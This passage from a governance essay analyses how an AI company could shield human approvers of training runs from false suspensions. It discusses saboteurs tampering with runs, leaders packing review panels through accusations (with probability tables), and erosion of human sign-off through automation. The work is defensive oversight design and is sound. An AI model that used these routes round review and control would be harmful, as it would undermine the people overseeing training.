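However, the company can stop the theft without dismissing anyone, because the suspension on full pay proposed earlier would cut off the approver's access to its systems at once. For an approver paid $1 million a year, this costs about $2,700 a day, or $82,000 for a month. But an honest approver who is about to veto a tampered run can lose their role just as quickly, because of an accusation that nobody has checked.

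A hearing before the suspension would protect that honest approver better, but it would let a saboteur keep access for longer. The hearing should therefore come straight after the suspension. The standing arbitrators would decide within three days whether there was reasonable suspicion, and within 30 days whether the company had proved its case. The security team may not want to reveal how it detected the activity, so the arbitrators could examine those details in private with a technical expert and tell the approver enough to answer the accusation. The expert would need logs from a system that the company's leaders can't edit, because otherwise a leader could invent the evidence.

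Drawing a replacement at random from the pool lets the review continue while the arbitrators decide, and stops leaders from filling the seat with an ally. On its own, a random replacement doesn't help the approver who lost the seat, and it gives leaders who dislike the original panel a reason to make accusations, so the company needs all three measures.

Most suspended approvers would probably be innocent. Suppose that each year one approver in 1,000 becomes a saboteur, and monitoring catches 80% of saboteurs but wrongly flags 2% of honest approvers. Only about one in 26 suspensions would then involve a saboteur. In a pool of 60, the company would wrongly suspend about one person a year. This is a good reason to keep paying suspended approvers and to treat suspension as routine. Anyone the arbitrators clear should return to the same seat, with the lost time added to their term.

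If the arbitrators find that an approver was a saboteur, other reviewers should recheck everything that person approved. At ten reviews a year, that is at most 30 reviews over a three-year term. The company should check data and code that the saboteur wrote even more carefully. Under a single-veto rule, one dishonest reviewer can't approve a tampered run alone, but an engineer who can alter the material after the panel has approved it may be able to tamper with a run without the panel's help.

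### How leaders could abuse suspensions

A leader could use false accusations to change a panel one member at a time. Suppose 12 of the 60 approvers are compliant reviewers, the leader knows who they are, and all three panel members must approve a run. The table shows the chance that the leader gets a panel of three compliant reviewers.

| What the leader can do | Chance of a fully compliant panel |
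|---|---|
| Suspend nobody | 0.6% |
| Suspend one member and choose the replacement | 9.9% |
| Suspend one member, with one random replacement | 2.3% |
| Suspend two members, with one random replacement each | 5.0% |
| Suspend one member, with two random replacements | 0.9% |
| Suspend two members, with two random replacements each | 1.0% |

Replacing a suspended member at random removes most of what the leader gains from a single false accusation, but each further accusation improves the leader's chances. Drawing two replacements for every suspended member almost eliminates the gain, because the leader then needs both of them to be compliant. This takes one more person's time for each suspension, which seems a small burden. No company is known to use this rule.

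A suspension, like a dismissal, should leave the approver's existing vetoes in force. A saboteur could then delay a run with a false objection, but only until the board committee had reviewed the objection.

The company should also limit who can suspend an approver. The security team could, but the managers of the run under review could not. Whoever orders the suspension would have to send the arbitrators a specific written accusation the same day. If the arbitrators did not confirm it within three days, the approver would go back to reviewing. The security chief usually reports to the chief executive, so these rules can't prevent a first false accusation. But the arbitrators, who are independent, would hear about it quickly and could notice if most of the suspended approvers had recently vetoed something.

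The permitted grounds could also expand over time. The US government recently created a second way to remove federal employees, based on their "suitability" for public service, which avoids the usual protections for staff accused of misconduct. FEDmanager's *New OPM Rule Makes It Easier to Remove Federal Employees* reports that the grounds include theft, but also filing tax returns late and refusing to sign a required nondisclosure agreement. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) reasonably argued that the government could more easily reject an applicant for past misconduct than remove an employee for the same conduct. But an AI company that first suspended people for stealing weights could later extend its rule to careless emails. The contract should list the grounds, such as theft, sabotage or sharing credentials, and let approvers vote on any addition.

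### How a company may respond to the cost

An employer that finds protected staff too expensive may protect fewer of them. In February 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a final rule creating a category of "policy-influencing" federal jobs without the usual civil service protections. According to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), the government's reasons included improving accountability and removing staff who bring partisanship into their work. Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) reports that the government could reclassify about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce, and that unions are challenging the rule in court. An AI company could similarly avoid protecting its approvers by calling them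 advisers and giving the final signature to an executive.

The company could also keep the scheme but employ fewer approvers. Cutting the pool from 60 to 20 would save about $1 million a year on the six-month delays. But a leader would then need only nine compliant approvers, instead of 23, to have at least a 5% chance of drawing three of them for a panel. Each remaining approver would also have 30 reviews a year instead of ten, leaving less time for each. The saving looks small next to these risks.

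Using contractors as reviewers would avoid the procedure, but the company would save little unless it gave them less protection than employees, which would make them easier to pressure.

A company's most likely response to removal protection is to automate the approvers' work. Acharya and colleagues looked for signs that the US dismissal laws had pushed companies towards labour-saving technology, and found no significant increase in research spending. That evidence is indirect, and it comes from a period when software could not review code or data by itself. AI companies already automate much of this work, and they can replace an AI reviewer without holding a hearing. They would have good reasons to automate more even without removal protection, but protection would give them another.

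Using AI tools to find problems could make a small pool of approvers more effective. But the company might gradually remove the human signature, for example by requiring it only for changes that the AI reviewer flags. The scheme should therefore set a minimum number of human approvals for each type of run, and require both the independent directors and the approvers to agree to any reduction. The company could still save money by making each review easier.

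### Protecting a few people well or many people weakly

A company with a fixed budget for protection has to choose how many staff to cover. A budget of $15 million a year would provide $250,000 each for 60 approvers or $25,000 each for 600 staff. The smaller sum might pay for notice periods and some legal advice, but it would do little for an approver who could lose $3.2 million. The larger sum could cover arbitration and much of the guarantee on shares. A leader who wants a tampered run approved needs particular people's signatures, so it makes sense to spend most on the people who can refuse to sign. The company is also more likely to keep a scheme that covers 2% of its 3,000 staff than one that makes 20% of them hard to dismiss.

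However, the approvers may never see the tampering. Somebody might alter a dataset after the review or run an unapproved job at night, and the first people to notice could be infrastructure engineers with no role in approvals. If ten such engineers see something odd and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If modest protection doubled each engineer's chance of reporting to 20%, that figure would rise to 89%. This assumes that the engineers decide independently, which is optimistic because frightened colleagues tend to influence each other.

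Both arguments seem right, and they support the earlier proposal to give approvers strong protection from removal and everyone else protection for reporting. Requiring permission before each dismissal makes the cost grow with the size of the group. It is harder to decide how to protect people in between, such as the engineer who runs the approval software. That engineer signs nothing but could let a run start without any signatures, so should probably get the same protection as approvers.
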